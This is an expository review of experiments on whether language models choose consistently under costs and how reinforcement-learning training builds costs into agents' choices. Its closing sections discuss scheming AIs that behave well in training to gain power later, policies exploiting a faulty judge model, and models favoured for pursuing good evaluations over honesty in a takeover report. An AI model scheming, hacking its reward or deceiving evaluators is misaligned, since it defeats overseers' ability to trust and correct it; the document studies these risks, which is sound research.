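In 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues published an early budget test of a language model, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, to divide budgets between two goods in four domains: risky assets, payments now or later, money for oneself or someone else, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than the human comparison group's.

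This score is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems, because a model that spent half of every budget on each good, whatever the prices, would score exactly 1. With only two goods, any loop of purchases also contains two that conflict directly, so the test could never detect a purely three-way loop like the one with goods A, B and C. Chen and colleagues also used few budgets, and they found that the scores depended on how they worded the choices.

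### Trading return against risk

Later experiments test more conditions on more models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Seven models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their stored numbers, so Buchanan and Foster could read the exact probability of each letter. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

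When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it in every pair. Models that favoured portfolio A over B and B over C also usually favoured A over C. This held in at least 95 per cent of such chains for 11 of the models, and in 86 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a score to each model's choices, equal to expected return minus β times risk. They measured risk as the standard deviation squared plus the return squared, so a larger β means a more cautious model. Every model was cautious, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The second offers 4 more points of return for 880 more units of risk, so a model should favour it if its β is below 4/880, or about 0.0045. Given how strongly each model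 responds to differences in the score, Qwen 3 (8B) should pick the riskier portfolio about 60 per cent of the time, and Ministral 3 (8B), the most cautious of the 12, about 36 per cent.

In the open-weight models, this formula accounts for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model favours one letter. It fits some of the other models much less well, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet worst. Even so, this is good evidence of a price response, because the choices shift with return and risk by roughly the amounts the formula implies. The test was slightly easier to pass than the starlings' test because Buchanan and Foster estimated β from the choices, although they fixed the form of the currency in advance.

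Details that should not matter affected the models' choices. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models chose their favoured letter more than 95 per cent of the time on average, whereas an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers to keep the bias out of their other results. The good scores for dominance and loops therefore describe a model's average over two orders, but a user who asks once gets an answer for only one order.

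Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds stay the same. Llama 3.1 (8B) did best with 0.920 and Gemma 4 (31B) worst with 0.122, which correspond to the odds changing by factors of about 1.2 and 15. But Gemma 4 responds far more strongly to everything, including return. One extra unit of the fitted currency, roughly a percentage point of return, multiplies its odds by 4.4, and Llama's by only 1.04. Dividing the effect of the added portfolio by this response shows how much return the distraction is worth:

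| Open-weight model | Score for added option | Change in odds | Equivalent in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | × 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | × 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | × 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | × 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | × 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | × 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | × 15 | 1.8 |

The last two columns are rough estimates because they treat each model's average score as if every menu had produced it. Still, the model with the worst score would give up the least return to the distraction, less than half as much as the model with the best score. Being decisive worsens a model's score, whereas a model that tossed a coin for every choice would get a perfect 1.

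Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow their formula, one with β set to 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045. On new menus, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. The score for added options rose to 0.948 in the first copy and fell to 0.800 in the second. But both copies became far more responsive to return, so by the conversion in the table, the distraction shrank from about 4 points to 0.1 and 0.6. Training can evidently produce a consistent trade-off when the designers specify it and train on it directly.

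### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Economists more often test choices under risk against the axioms of expected utility, which hold when an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses questionnaires to test language models on four of these axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity, and an independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not reverse the preference between them. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across several model families and sizes.

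In a separate task, Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, choose between a sure amount and a gamble. A 10 per cent chance of $100, for example, is worth $10 on average, so a model that maximises average winnings should prefer it to a sure $5. When it wrote out its reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average value exceeded the sure amount. It weighted outcomes nearly in line with their stated probabilities and, unlike most people, gave losses hardly more weight than gains. However, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, though the question gave no reason to favour either.

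When Tak and colleagues instructed the model to feel afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, whatever the gamble was worth. Yet emotional instructions like this one lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model that always refuses to gamble can satisfy the axioms without comparing costs and benefits, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is weighing anything.

A model can also rank two gambles one way when it chooses between them and the other way when it prices them. An 80 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask a higher price for the riskier one. In 2026, an experimenter gave 28 such pairs to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, asking for the choice and the two selling prices in separate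 sessions. With reasoning at its lowest setting, the models' choices and prices implied different rankings 48 per cent of the time.

In the experiment, the models chose the safer of two gambles but priced the riskier one higher in 39 per cent of comparisons, and did the reverse in fewer than 10 per cent. Random answers would conflict half the time, but the conflicts would be split evenly between the two directions. Conflicts were rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models could compare gambles when no trade-off was involved. The experimenter describes the write-up as unfinished. Each answer also came from a separate session, so the results don't show that a model would contradict itself within a single conversation. They do suggest that the models don't use a single scale of value for both choosing and pricing, so an observer who inferred a scale from a model's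 choices would often mispredict its prices.

### Noise or several rankings

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted one utility function to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, treating inconsistent answers as random error around a single ranking. They reported a better fit in larger models. On this view, preferences become more coherent as models grow, and the remaining loops come from chance.

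Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone can explain inconsistent choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw each pair in four wordings and both orders.

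If every item has a fixed value and the noise on each item is independent, the choice probabilities must obey a stricter rule than the ban on loops. A model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this rule. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the shortfall was larger than chance would produce if the rule held, and this remained true when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

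Chawla and colleagues propose that each of a model's answers comes from one of several internally consistent orderings, picked at random. They tested this by fitting a mixture of up to five orderings and using it to predict comparisons they had held back. In most cases the mixture predicted these as well as a single ordering or better, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

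A model whose choices fit several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering placed Denver forty-first, while two others, which together carried 41 per cent of the weight, placed it third. Denver is actually nineteenth. The model's knowledge of Denver seems unstable, and an observer who saw only its choices could easily mistake this for an unstable preference.

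A mixture can't be the whole explanation either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture collapsed to one ordering, although nearly all the combinations had failed the test for independent noise. One likely reason is that some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose a traveller always prefers a trip to Paris plus a dollar to the same trip without the dollar, but picks Paris over Rome only half the time. The rule then requires her to choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome every time, though an extra dollar would hardly make her always choose Paris. Her choices break the rule even though they contain no loop and her values haven't changed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of correlated noise from a mixture with their data.

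Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, got a different result for moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongful acts, each act violating one of seven moral principles such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which was worse. They presented six sets of descriptions in two orders to each model, which produced 60 sets of choices. As in the portfolio experiment, they measured the probability of each answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

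In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking. A model that chose at random, with equal odds, in all 21 pairs would produce a ranking in about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, even though a mixture allows more freedom than a single ranking. This is possible because the single-ranking test checks only which option the model picks more often, while the mixture test also checks how often the model picks it. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 60 per cent. Its more frequent choices form the ranking A, B, C. But it picks C over A 40 per cent of the time, so the frequencies for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.2, and under any mixture of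 rankings they can add up to at most 2.

The order of the two descriptions mattered here too. Reversing it changed the ranking, or which choices broke it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking nearly reversed. A model that merely favoured the description it read first could behave this way, and it would pass the test for a single ranking if the pairs followed a fixed sequence.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models passed the tests for both a single ranking and a mixture. Their averaged rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues. Their data span four wordings and both orders, so some of the rankings they recovered could be effects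 of wording or position.

A single ranking with independent noise therefore doesn't describe these models' choices exactly, though it can still predict most of them. In DeepSeek-R1's answers on cities, for instance, about 6 per cent of the triples broke the stricter rule. Mazeika and colleagues could be right that the approximation improves as models get larger, even if it never becomes exact. The order of the options can also change the ranking itself, which is a more serious problem for claims about costs, because an experimenter who changes a price and the layout at once can't tell which one changed the choice.

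### Paying to look

In all these experiments, the costs were figures or descriptions in a question. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 models play a game in which they paid for information, and compared them with people who had played the same game. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each kind of prize. The value of each prize is shown, but the cells, which state how many of each prize a basket contains, are hidden. Opening a cell usually costs 2 points. The player opens as many cells as it likes, picks a basket, and earns the value of the prizes in that basket minus the points it spent.

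In the version of the game that Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had earlier tested on eight models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, the prize values always add up to 30, and each cell holds a number from 0 to 10. A basket picked blindly is therefore worth 5 × 30 = 150 points on average, while good play earns about 184. If one prize is worth 17 points and another 1, opening a cell in the 17-point row can change the estimate of a basket's value by up to 85 points, and opening one in the 1-point row by at most 5. A player that weighs costs against benefits opens cells in the valuable rows and stops when another look is unlikely to change its choice.

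In one set of games that didn't steer players towards an option, people earned 161 points on average and GPT-5 earned 167. GPT-4o Mini often opened whole rows or columns and earned 143, less than it would have earned by picking blindly. GPT-3.5 Turbo opened very little and earned 146.

Cherep and colleagues then changed how the game presented the options. In some rounds it offered a default basket, the one containing the most prizes regardless of their value. People chose this basket 51 per cent of the time when it was not labelled as the default and 88 per cent when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. In other rounds the game suggested a basket at random and opened one of its best cells for free. The suggestion came either early or after a first choice, and this timing had no effect on what a basket was worth. People took an early suggestion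 35 per cent of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. When the suggestion came after a first choice, people took it 25 per cent of the time. Many models took it in 42 to 77 per cent of rounds, but o3 Mini did so in only 7 per cent.

Accepting every default worked well because it saved all the points a player would otherwise spend on looking. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points when a default was available, at least as much as people did. The results with random suggestions, unlike those with defaults, show that many models were following a habit. A player that weighed costs and benefits would rely on the defaults but check the suggestions more carefully, as people generally did. People still earned 171 to 174 points with suggestions, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

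In another variation, opening a cell cost 1 point in one randomly chosen row and 3 points in the others. When the cheaper row was not the most valuable one, people still started there 57 per cent of the time, and several models did so in more than 90 per cent of rounds. Cherep and colleagues count this as following a bad cue. That is fair when the cheaper row's prize is worth almost nothing, but starting there can be sensible when its prize is nearly as valuable as the best one. At worst, these models responded to the cost of information and neglected its benefit.

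The strongest reasoning models did better. With their usual settings, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults, suggestions or cheap rows. When the game opened six cells in advance, most models also earned more when the cells were more informative. GPT-5 earned 172 points with randomly chosen cells and 180 with the most useful ones, while GPT-4o Mini earned between 130 and 138 regardless of which cells were opened. GPT-5's behaviour in this game comes close to cost-benefit choice as the starling experiments measured it.

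### What written reasoning changes

In three of these experiments, models behaved more consistently when they reasoned in writing first. Tak and colleagues found this when testing the expected-utility axioms. In the experiment on pricing gambles, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest reduced the rate at which models' choices conflicted with their prices from 48 to 31 per cent, and all four models improved. In the hidden-prize game, GPT-5 accepted 99 per cent of defaults with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it accepted fewer than people did.

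More reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the cheap but less valuable row more often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Asking the older models to think step by step, without the training that reasoning models receive, barely reduced their sensitivity to nudges. A conflict rate of 31 per cent at the highest setting is still high for models that can easily multiply a probability by a payoff.

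The game's points also don't include the cost of reasoning. In the default rounds, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times more to run with low reasoning than with minimal, and over 100 times more with medium. If the points included this cost, accepting every default with minimal reasoning might well be the better choice.

If a model chooses more consistently when it writes out its reasoning, that doesn't show it would choose consistently without reasoning. A model that becomes consistent by writing out expected values is still E-rational over those choices, but its consistency depends on the written calculation and may disappear when it acts without one. In Kacelnik's terms, better reasoning has produced better consistency, as it does for a shopper who compares unit prices with a calculator.

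The portfolio experiment provides the best evidence of cost-benefit choice without written reasoning. The open-weight models answered with one letter, which left no room to deliberate in writing, yet one formula captures well how they traded return against risk. The same condition also produced the strong bias toward one letter and the sensitivity to added options. Without written reasoning, the models therefore respond to costs and benefits in roughly the right direction, but irrelevant details can outweigh moderate differences in value. The models may still do some calculation internally before the first letter appears, so the absence of written reasoning does not rule out something like reasoning.

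### Answers and actions

Most of these tests are questionnaires in which the model reads a description and names an option, and then the session ends. No money changes hands, and the model does no extra work whichever option it picks. The question also states the costs and benefits in numbers or a short description, whereas an agent repairing a sorting function has to work out how long the repair will take and how closely anyone will check it. A model that is very good at comparing stated numbers could still be poor at noticing costs that nobody has stated.

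Language models could also look more rational in tests than they are when they act. A model has read many textbook problems about gambles and portfolios, and may answer a new one as a student would in an exam. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values that models reported did not predict their later judgements. The hidden-prize game is closer to action, because the agent has to take several steps and each look reduces its score, but the points are still only numbers in a prompt. Cherep and colleagues call the game stylised and say it can't show how large the effects would be in real use, though they point to other work in which similar nudges had large effects on agents shopping on realistic websites.

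These experiments also do not connect consistency to how developers train agents. Developers commonly adjust models by having people or other models compare pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports no GARP test on models trained with newer versions of this method. Such a test would not be hard to set up, since the budget could be computing time instead of money.

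## How training builds rewards and costs into an agent's choices

An agent can check its work when the check takes little compute, and skip it when the check takes a lot, without comparing the two options at the time. The comparison can happen earlier, over thousands of attempts in training, and leave the agent with only a set of probabilities for each action. Suppose an agent repairs faulty functions and can run one extra check before it submits each repair. The check raises the share of repairs that work from 70 to 85 per cent. Training gives a reward of 1 for a working repair and subtracts 0.05 for running the check, so the average reward is 0.80 with the check and 0.70 without it.

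### The policy-gradient update

Developers usually train such agents with policy-gradient methods. The agent attempts a task several times, and a training program scores each attempt. The program then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. In symbols, let θ stand for the agent's stored numbers, π(a) for the probability they give to action a, r(a) for its reward, c(a) for whatever costs training charges, and b for the average of r − c over the attempts. After sampling an action, the program changes the stored numbers by

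η × (r(a) − c(a) − b) × ∇ log π(a).

The last term is the direction to move the stored numbers to make the action more likely. The bracket, called the advantage, determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The step size η is small. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical current version, used on a small coding model, in which the program samples 16 attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other 15.

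If the agent starts by checking half the time, its average net reward is 0.75. A working repair earns 0.95 with a check, which is 0.20 above the average, and 1 without, which is 0.25 above. Successes therefore strengthen skipping more than checking. But repairs fail twice as often without the check, and a failure scores 0.75 below the average without a check and 0.80 below with one. Over many attempts, these effects average 0.05 in favour of checking and 0.05 against skipping. Training compares the two options only through the combined effect of many updates, and the finished agent need not store the charge, the success rates or any estimate of either.

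These updates keep making the agent more likely to run the check until it always does. Without something to counteract them, even a small difference in net reward would eventually lead the agent to always or never run the check.

### A charge for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models usually begin with a model that already writes well, and they have often charged it for moving away from that starting policy, π₀. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the trained agent takes. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the policy must pay for making responses more likely that the starting policy considered unlikely. With β as the price of each unit of divergence, training tries to maximise

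average of (r(a) − c(a)) − β × KL divergence.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help. The quantity r(a) − c(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must therefore be the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp((r(a) − c(a))/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and shows that there is only one optimum when β is above zero. For the agent with the extra check, the formula multiplies the starting odds by the exponential of the net gain from checking, divided by β. With even starting odds, this gives:

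| Charge for the check | Net gain from checking | Checks run at β = 0.1 | Checks run at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 27% | 0.7% |

The agent's response to the charge is gradual when β is high and nearly all-or-nothing when β is low. The top row shows the agent's behavior when training applies no charge. At the lower β, the agent almost always checks, regardless of the cost to the user. It does so even if each check costs the user 0.25 in computing and waiting, which leaves the user 0.10 worse off per check on average.

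The agent's habits before training also affect the result. If it had started out checking 10 per cent of the time, then with a charge of 0.05 it would end up checking 23 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 94 per cent at β = 0.02. An observer who saw the 23 per cent and assumed even starting odds would infer a charge of 0.27 instead of 0.05.

The formula is another form of the fixed-value model of random choice. The value of an action is its net reward divided by β, plus the logarithm of its starting probability. Raising an action's penalty by β lowers its value by one and divides its odds by about 2.7. To an economist, an agent trained this way would appear to weigh costs with some noise.

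Two theories of decision-making with limited information lead to the same formula. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) derived it for a decision-maker who loses utility by processing the information needed to depart from a default. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) began with a chooser who doesn't know which option is best and can learn more, but loses utility in proportion to how much uncertainty the learning removes. The chooser's best strategy follows the formula, with the utility lost per unit of information in place of β. Its default probabilities are its own average choice frequencies, which it determines as part of finding that strategy, whereas in training they come from the starting model. The likeness is only mathematical. Unlike a hurried shopper who saves thought by sticking to a habit, an agent doesn't save any by staying near its starting policy. Developers set β to protect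 the model's existing abilities, so a gradual response to costs is not evidence that the agent is economizing on thought.

People who study trained agents also have an advantage over economists, because they can know the agent's objective in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that economists try to recover the objective from data, while engineers usually take it as given. Someone with access to the training set-up knows the reward, the charges and β, and can measure the starting policy by sampling from it. The formula then has no parameters left to adjust, much as in the starling experiment, where measured energy fixed the predictions. The formula's predictions hold only if training reaches the optimum, and only for situations that occurred in training.

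That last condition matters because the table compares agents trained under different charges, not one agent facing different charges. An agent trained only with a charge of 0.05 would still check 73 per cent of the time if the charge rose to 0.25 after training. For a single agent to respond to the charge, training has to vary it and the situation has to reveal it, for example through a note on how long the tests take to run. The formula then applies to each situation separately, and the agent can learn a different frequency for each. How it behaves at charges outside the range used in training depends on how its training generalises, which the formula doesn't cover.

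### Training without the penalty

Many developers now leave the penalty out. The Mellum 2 team set β to zero, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* notes that recent large open training systems have converged on doing the same. *CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that the penalty on a word grows without limit as the word's probability under the starting model approaches zero, so it can overwhelm the reward where the model might discover a new way of reasoning. Models trained without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark, although including it helped keep models' confidence and factual claims accurate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety when the starting model is capable but holds back learning when that model is weak.

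The penalty is also poor at preventing bad behaviour, because it discourages unfamiliar behaviour of any kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, describes runs in which reward keeps rising while performance on held-out tests falls, and recommends a β of at least 0.001. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), β values from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference to how far policies exploited the faulty judge model that scored them.

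*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the agent, because otherwise the penalty may come to dominate and slow training down. A moving reference limits how fast the agent changes, but not how far it can eventually go. If the reference moves after every round, each round applies the formula to the result of the previous one, and the exponents add up. With β = 1 and a charge of 0.05, the agent would run the check 52 per cent of the time after one round, 73 per cent after ten and 99.3 per cent after fifty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also measures the divergence from the policy that produced the latest data, and each of his improvement steps has a solution of the same form as this formula.

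Even without a penalty, several other features of training limit the movement. The Mellum 2 team used clipping, which stops an update from raising a word's probability further once it has risen by 28 per cent in that step, or lowering it further once it has fallen by 20 per cent. This too limits only the speed of movement. At 28 per cent a step, a word with a probability of one in a million would become near-certain in fewer than 60 steps, and one of the team's two runs lasted 500. The team also used a very small step size and capped the size of each update.

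Stopping training early has much the same effect as the penalty. In the simplest version of the agent with the extra check, one adjustable number sets the odds of checking, and every update uses exact averages. If training with a charge of 0.05 stops when the agent checks 73 per cent of the time, the same amount of training with no charge brings it to 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under the penalised formula. A short training run can therefore make an agent respond gradually to costs without any penalty.

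The agent also learns only from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce behaviour that the agent never tries. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with success as the only reward and no penalty. For the same gain on the new task, it lost less of its earlier ability than copies trained on fixed example answers. On the science task, they compared four methods that varied whether the model learned from its own attempts and whether it also learned from wrong answers. Models that learned from their own attempts stayed close to where they started, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

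Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. If the agent can represent any mixture of actions, this is the starting policy with the failures removed and the successes in their original proportions. Suppose an agent knows two repair methods that always work, one taking 10 steps and the other 100, and begins by using each half the time. If training rewards only success, the agent will still use each half the time at the end, even if its user would prefer the short one. Even a tiny penalty per step makes training favour the short method, because shorter attempts then score above average.

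### Costs that training charges

A cost can affect an agent's choices if training subtracts it from the reward, if the learning process favours lower-cost behaviour, or if someone states it in a prompt. Other people may also bear costs that have no effect on the agent's choices.

Developers most often add a penalty for length. Models that reason in writing tend to write more as training proceeds, and every word uses computing time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor, slightly below 1, for each token of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). With a factor of 0.999, a correct answer would earn about 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.82 after 200. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so this method penalizes length only when the answer is correct, whereas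 a flat penalty per token would apply to wrong answers too.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that when the per-step discount factor is close enough to 1, the best available policy is the shortest of those with the highest chance of success. With a lower factor, a faster but less reliable policy can be the best. Suppose one method always succeeds on the third step and another succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the second. The faster method earns more only if the factor is below 0.9.

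Their experiments fit this account:

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder mathematics | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, harder mathematics | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

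Accuracy stayed the same partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount. They tried several, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The results therefore show that these models were writing unnecessary text, and that a mild discount can remove it. In tests on another model, stronger discounts shortened its answers further but could lower its accuracy.

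Penalising length can also make an agent leave out necessary parts of its answer. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward by the length of the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting the grader needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

One version of the Mellum 2 model was supposed to answer briefly, but during training it began to reason at length in its answers, with frequent interjections such as "wait" and "hmm". The Mellum 2 team reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The model seems to have done more than avoid the penalty by reasoning just as long in different words. The rate per thousand characters differed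 less between the runs, at 0.21 compared with 0.75, which implies that the penalized model's answers were also about two-thirds shorter.

For tool use, the team limited each attempt to ten rounds instead of penalizing each round. With this limit, using a ninth round doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the task needs more than one round after it. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to save tool calls on short tasks, even if its user pays for each one.

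### Costs that nobody put in the reward

Training may favour behaviour that needs less computation, even without an explicit penalty for computation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such "speed costs" in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether an AI system might behave well in training only as a means to gain power later. Such a system would have to do extra reasoning to decide to behave well and then to look for its opportunity. Training might disfavour this reasoning because it uses capacity that could have earned reward, or because training favours faster computation regardless of its effect on reward. Carlsmith estimates very roughly that the decision to behave well could take ten of a model's 10,000 sequential steps, or 0.1 per cent of its computation.

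Carlsmith adds that a difference this small could easily be lost among other influences, such as when developers stop training. The formula for the penalised optimum also suggests a small effect. If losing 0.1 per cent of its computation lowered an agent's reward by 0.001, then at β = 0.02 the frequency of the behaviour that causes this loss would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent.

The KL penalty can itself create an unintended cost. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates what a model writes from its decisions to stop or continue. Only the penalty on writing grows with the length of the text. In a worked example, the penalty on writing is more than twice as strong as the penalty on one decision and over 80 times as strong as the penalty on the other.

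Costs and benefits that appear only in a prompt affect an agent's choices only if earlier training has made it respond to such statements. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, told language models that their "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. With a small model and a fixed budget, the agents solved 52 of 60 tasks with this message and 54 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the models almost always solved three of the four kinds of task anyway, so the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement outside the 15 scheduling tasks. The message also didn't attach a reward or cost to any particular action. Models did respond to stated risks and returns in the portfolio experiments, but those questions were entirely about those numbers.

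Su's experiment also gives an idea of how large the costs to others can be. A router outside the agents sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to reason, and any task that failed got a retry. With the neutral prompt, the success rate rose from 90 to 100 per cent, but the cost of running the models rose almost fivefold at the prices Su assumed. Whether the improvement was worth the money depends on the user. A training program that rewarded only success would favour the more expensive arrangement however much it cost.

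An agent can also harm others in ways unrelated to computing. The Mellum 2 team rewarded their model for coding, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. In the version trained to answer briefly, the score on multi-step tool use rose from 43 to 66 per cent, while the rate of harmful responses on a safety benchmark rose from 8 to 23 per cent. The team did not test what caused the increase in harmful responses, but we would expect it if training rewards helpful answers without penalising harmful ones. The increase also limits what we can conclude from Shenfeld and colleagues, whose tests of earlier abilities did not measure whether models still refused harmful requests.

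### The best program for a limited machine

If time spent deliberating hurts an agent's results, the agent may do better by responding out of habit than by weighing every choice. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) developed a standard of rationality around this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on average on the same machine and in the same environment. The standard applies to the whole program, including the time it spends computing, so no single decision has to be the best possible.

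Suppose half of the repair agent's tasks are easy, with a 95 per cent success rate whether or not it checks. On the hard half, checking raises success from 45 to 75 per cent. The average success rates are still 70 per cent without checking and 85 per cent with it, so with a charge of 0.05 per check, a program that always checks earns 0.80. A program that checks only the hard tasks would earn 0.825, minus the charge for telling hard tasks from easy ones. If that charge is 0.03 per task, the selective program earns 0.795, and checking everything is better. An observer would see the agent waste checks on easy tasks, but deciding case by case whether to check would lower its earnings, because sorting the tasks adds a charge of 0.03 per task and saves only 0.025 in checks.

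Training resembles a search for a bounded-optimal program, since each setting of the model's weights is a different program for the same machine. But the search moves in small steps from one starting point and can end well short of the best program. It also optimizes the reward as written, so if the reward doesn't penalize computing time, training will tend to produce programs that use more of it than the user would want.

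### Being shaped by reward and pursuing it

In a policy-gradient update, reward is a number that scales a change to the agent's stored values, and it strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. The update does not require the agent to want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, arguing that people wrongly picture reward as a prize that the agent receives and learns to seek. What the agent ends up pursuing, if anything, depends on which computation was strengthened.

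The repair agent might run its check because it follows a fixed rule about unfamiliar code, pursues working code, or pursues a high score. Any of these could produce a check rate of 73 per cent in training. Turner also argued that an agent with other goals could have a reason to avoid taking control of its own reward, since further training on that reward would change its goals. A person can refuse an addictive drug for a similar reason.

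Turner's argument shows that an agent trained on reward need not pursue reward, but it does not show that agents will usually pursue something else. In a 2022 report on the risk of AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra argued that human evaluators make mistakes, and that when they do, a model that does whatever earns the best evaluation will outscore an honest one. Training would then favour the model that pursues good evaluations. Developers strengthen this effect when they discard training runs that score badly. Turner's account also fits some systems less well than others. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high predicted totals, so predicted reward does guide its choices.

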